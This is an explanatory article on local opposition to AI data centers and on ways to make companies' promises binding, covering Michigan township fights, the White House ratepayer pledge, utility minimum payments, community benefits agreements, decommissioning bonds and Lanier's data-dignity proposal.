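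Microsoft's vaguest promise is AI training and support for nonprofits. The company will offer free courses in schools, put AI tools on library computers and match each employee's donations and volunteering up to $15,000 a year. It commits no particular sum to any town, and some of the training will presumably teach people to use its own products. Faith groups in Indiana asked Microsoft for a binding community fund worth 1% of a data center's cost, or $10 million for a $1 billion campus. Barrientos reports in *Microsoft Silent After Church Groups Seek 1% of Data Center Costs* that the company had not replied months later.

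### How Michigan responded

In Gaines Township, near Grand Rapids, Microsoft faced opposition before and after it announced the plan. More than 300 people came to a meeting in December 2025 to oppose its data center, and the fire marshal closed the meeting because the hall could hold only 250, Allegan County News reported. Microsoft's *Gaines Charter Township public meeting recap* (2026) describes a March event where the company presented its ideas on energy, water and jobs. At a rezoning hearing the next month, its representatives said the data center would not raise electricity costs and would replenish more water than it used. More than 600 people attended, most of them living within a mile of the site, and the speakers were overwhelmingly opposed. According to Development Docket's *Over 600 Residents Pack Michigan Township Hearing to Oppose Microsoft Data Center* (2026), the company could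 not answer basic questions about water.

Microsoft was also considering a $1 billion campus in Lowell Township, and it told Michigan Public (2026) that it would refine its application to reflect local priorities. In May the township board voted 5 to 2 against a six-month moratorium on data centers. The audience booed and threatened to recall board members, according to WGVU's *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center* (2026). The vote allowed the project to continue, but it does not show that residents had agreed to it.

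Any company would have struggled in Michigan that spring. In a University of Michigan survey, about 74% of local officials expected most of their residents to oppose a large data center nearby, and 2% expected most to support one, according to CLOSUP's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*. There is no sign in these townships that Microsoft's promises changed many minds, though nobody knows how many people would have turned out against a company that promised nothing. In April the plan was only three months old, so Microsoft had little to show that it would keep its promises.

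### The White House pledge and its imitators

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), agreeing to "build, bring, or buy" the electricity their data centers need and to pay its full cost. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they also agreed to pay for grid upgrades, negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the power, make backup generators available in emergencies, and hire locally.

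The pledge has no monitor and no penalty for breaking it. Under President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies will "voluntarily negotiate" their rates. Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, says the pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because states control electricity rates. The Kleinman Center's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, which quotes him, adds that a state with strict terms may lose data centers to other states.

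Peskoe may be slightly too harsh, since a regulator can remind a company of what it signed. But Amazon still opposed mandatory charges in Virginia a few months after signing. The pledge also leaves air pollution unaddressed. xAI did much of what the pledge calls for when it brought its own turbines to Southaven, which may have protected other customers from higher bills but did nothing to reduce pollution.

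Other companies made similar offers. OpenAI promised in January that its Stargate data centers would not raise their neighbors' electricity prices, according to Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026). Anthropic, which did not sign the pledge, said in February that it would pay all the costs of connecting its data centers to the grid, according to a dataset by the GitHub user pranava0x0. By October, with the midterms approaching, big technology companies were promising to take fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets or pay more, according to the Associated Press' *Facing Pushback on Data Centers, Tech Giants are Promising Hosts More Money* (2026). Two days after the election, OpenAI introduced a "National Community Compact" in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. It has also promised a yearly public report on local hiring, community investment,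 water and energy for a project in southern Ohio. Residents could use such a report to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promises, if someone independent verified the numbers.

### Making promises enforceable

A company's promise becomes enforceable when a regulator writes it into an electricity rate or when someone outside the company has a contract with it. A separate rate, such as Virginia's GS-5, puts data centers in their own class so that regulators can see what it costs to serve them and charge them for it. The rate applies to every large customer, including companies that made no promises.

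Many of these rates include a minimum payment. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for service then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had probably never meant to build many of the projects that disappeared.

The hypothetical utility used earlier to explain Virginia's bills also illustrates what a minimum payment is worth. Its 300,000 homes pay 60% of the shared fixed costs, or $400 each per year. A data center then needs new equipment costing $100 million a year, $60 million for power plants and $40 million for lines, and pays for all of it. The company signs a 14-year contract on Virginia's terms and closes the data center after five years.

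The company still owes 60% of the $60 million for power plants and 85% of the $40 million for lines, or $70 million a year. Over the nine remaining years, it pays $630 million. Other customers have to cover the missing $30 million a year, of which homes pay $18 million, or $60 each.

| Situation | Company pays per year | Each home pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data center open | $100 million | $400 |
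| Closed, with no minimum payment | Nothing | $600 |
| Closed, with Virginia's minimums | $70 million | $460 |

The protection ends with the contract. A utility may take thirty years to recover the cost of a power plant, so from the fifteenth year each home would pay $600 unless another customer had taken over the capacity. The contract also protects residents only if the company that signed it can pay. Developers often set up a separate company for each site, with few other assets, so a careful utility asks for collateral or a guarantee from the parent company.

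A community benefits agreement can address noise, schools and parks, which electricity rates don't affect. It is a contract in which a developer promises specific things to local groups or a local government, usually in return for their support, and they can sue if the developer breaks it. In a well-known early example from 2001, the developers of an entertainment district in Los Angeles agreed to local hiring, affordable housing and money for parks. Data center developers in Maryland have offered a $110 million package that includes a $30 million elementary school and a water reclamation system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*.

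Deciding who should sign can be hard. A county may accept a new school on behalf of everyone while one subdivision gets the noise. A group that takes the money may also have to give up its right to object, and neighbors who weren't part of the deal then lose an ally.

A community can also get enforceable terms without its residents' consent. In Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, officials rejected a $7 billion data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, and the developers sued. The township settled through a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the board undid a rezoning it had made after the judgment, which left residents with nothing to put to a referendum. Unlike Microsoft's plan, the judgment legally binds the developers,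 but residents never had the "clear say" that OpenAI's November compact says host communities should have.

### If the data center closes

A town that loses a data center may be left with an empty building and a budget shortfall. In *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers*, the Brazilian businessman Ricardo Semler (2026) estimates that servers last three to six years, cooling and electrical equipment seven to fifteen, and the building itself thirty to sixty, so the equipment may be obsolete decades before the building is. A conventional cabinet of computers drew 5 to 10 kilowatts five years ago, and an AI cabinet can now draw 100 to 250, so a hall designed for today's chips may not suit the next ones.

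Semler compares the risk to the Rust Belt, the part of the industrial Midwest where factories closed and left towns poor. He also recalls the late 1990s, when companies laid fiber-optic cable for an expected internet boom. The boom came, but the technology improved so quickly that they needed far less cable than they had buried. He argues that demand for computing could likewise keep growing while many of today's data centers become useless.

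There is little sign of this yet. Semler cites an estimate by the property firm JLL that only 1% of North America's data center space is empty, and he accepts that cheaper computing may increase demand. A site with a large grid connection would probably attract another user even if the old building had to be torn down. The Rust Belt comparison is also imperfect, because a closed factory put thousands of people out of work, while a town whose data center closed would lose mainly tax revenue. The risk is greatest in remote places with few other taxpayers, and Semler says 77% of planned data centers are in newer markets such as West Texas and northeast Louisiana.

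A town can prepare for a developer's departure by requiring a decommissioning bond, which is money the developer sets aside to clear the site. Congress used a similar method for the kind of land that the National Academy of Sciences committee had called a "National Sacrifice Area". Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to post a bond for restoring land before they strip-mine it.

### Designing a better neighbor

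Architects, including those covered in *Can data centres ever be well-designed?* (Dreith, 2026), have begun to ask whether they can make data centers easier to live beside. The American Society of Landscape Architects has started a series on the subject with *Data Centers Should Be Designed to Support Communities and Nature*.

Some of the best examples built so far share their heat. Meta's data center in Odense, Denmark, warms water for the city's district heating network, a system of pipes that carries it to homes. Meta designed the project to supply about 7,000 homes. An Equinix data center in Saint-Denis, outside Paris, helps heat the swimming center built for the 2024 Olympics. But Odense already had the pipes, which few American suburbs have. The heat is also lukewarm, so heat pumps have to raise its temperature, and people need it least in summer.

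Trees and attractive walls improve the view more than they reduce noise, and xAI's sound wall has not silenced its turbines. Distance reduces noise more reliably. Sound from a single fan drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is 12 decibels quieter at 400 meters than at 100, though the sound of a long row of fans fades more slowly at first. The developer needs more land to keep that much space around a building, but a county can require the space in its zoning rules even if the company doesn't offer it.

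### Data dignity

Data dignity, Lanier's plan to pay the people whose data AI systems use, is meant to share the gains from AI more widely. He and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, described it in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018). Few individuals could bargain with a large company, so contributors would join organizations that Lanier and Weyl call mediators of individual data. These would negotiate for their members and pass on the money, somewhat as a union or a music royalty society does.

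In his 2023 New Yorker essay, Lanier imagines a user who asks for an animated film about their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats. Software would calculate which painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers mattered most to the result. Those people would get credit and perhaps payment.

One way to measure someone's contribution is to retrain the model without their data and see how much worse the result is, but this fails when two people have supplied the same thing. Suppose an answer is worth $10, and either of two articles would have been enough to produce it. Removing one article changes nothing, so neither author would earn anything. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. Whichever article comes first adds $10 and the other adds nothing, so each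 author earns $5. But twenty contributors can form about a million combinations, each of which would need its own trained model, and a large AI system has many millions of contributors.

Researchers therefore use approximations such as influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would change if one piece of training data had counted slightly more. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to large language models in 2023 and found that the models' typical answers did not come from a handful of memorized passages. That makes it harder to pay the right people. Lanier replies that the system could at first credit only the few contributors who stand out in a particular case, then include more as unions and professional groups got involved.

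Critics also doubt that the payments would be worth having. If an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue gave a tenth of it to a billion contributors, each would get $5 a year. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner answer that the sums would become substantial if AI grew into a large part of the economy. Someone with rare knowledge could also earn much more than the average. A harder problem is that payment would give people a reason to flood the internet with material written to look useful. Paying for influence instead of volume would help, but people would learn to game that too. The cost of paying contributors might also protect the richest AI companies from new competitors that couldn't afford it.

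Even if data dignity worked, it would pay people who contribute data, and few of them live near a data center. Neighbors need payments based on where they live. Memphis has a rough version of this in its ordinance reserving part of xAI's property tax for nearby neighborhoods. Lanier's best-known remedy therefore addresses his complaint about how the industry presents AI, but does very little about the one about land.

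### The larger grievance

Even excellent local terms might leave many opponents unsatisfied. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and his frequent coauthor Nathan Sanders argue that the greater danger is the wealth and political power that AI companies are accumulating. They put US companies' spending on data centers this year at three-quarters of a trillion dollars, but note that the business software market alone is about twice as large and that AI companies hope to capture the value of whole industries.

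On this view, a fight over rezoning may suit the companies. They can withstand the loss of many proposals, and they would rather argue about buildings than about whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. Schneier and Sanders want states to regulate AI, and they support publicly controlled AI systems and a tax on AI computation. The tax could return money to people who live far from any data center, including those who pay higher electricity bills because of one.

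Some of Schneier and Sanders's evidence is weak. Opposition has been just as determined in the wealthy suburbs of Northern Virginia as in lower-income communities, where they write that it seems fiercest. Local fights have also won things that general complaints about corporate power have not, including Mount Pleasant's $4.9 million a year. Schneier and Sanders do call opposition to data centers a good starting point, so they disagree with local campaigners mostly about what should come next.

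Bapna, who leads the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wants to address distrust of AI and anger about data centers together. He contrasts the 75% opposition in Heatmap's survey with the 51% of Americans who were broadly receptive to data centers near them just over a year ago. The two figures come from different polls, so the size of the change is uncertain. In NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, says people feel "they no longer have control over the technology".

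At the Gaines Township hearing, residents mostly raised practical concerns about electricity, water, runoff and noise. Microsoft made promises about electricity and water, but people who distrust technology companies' claims about AI have little reason to believe their promises about water. A contract or an independent meter reading could reassure some of these people, but not a parent who expects the data center's computers to take their child's job.
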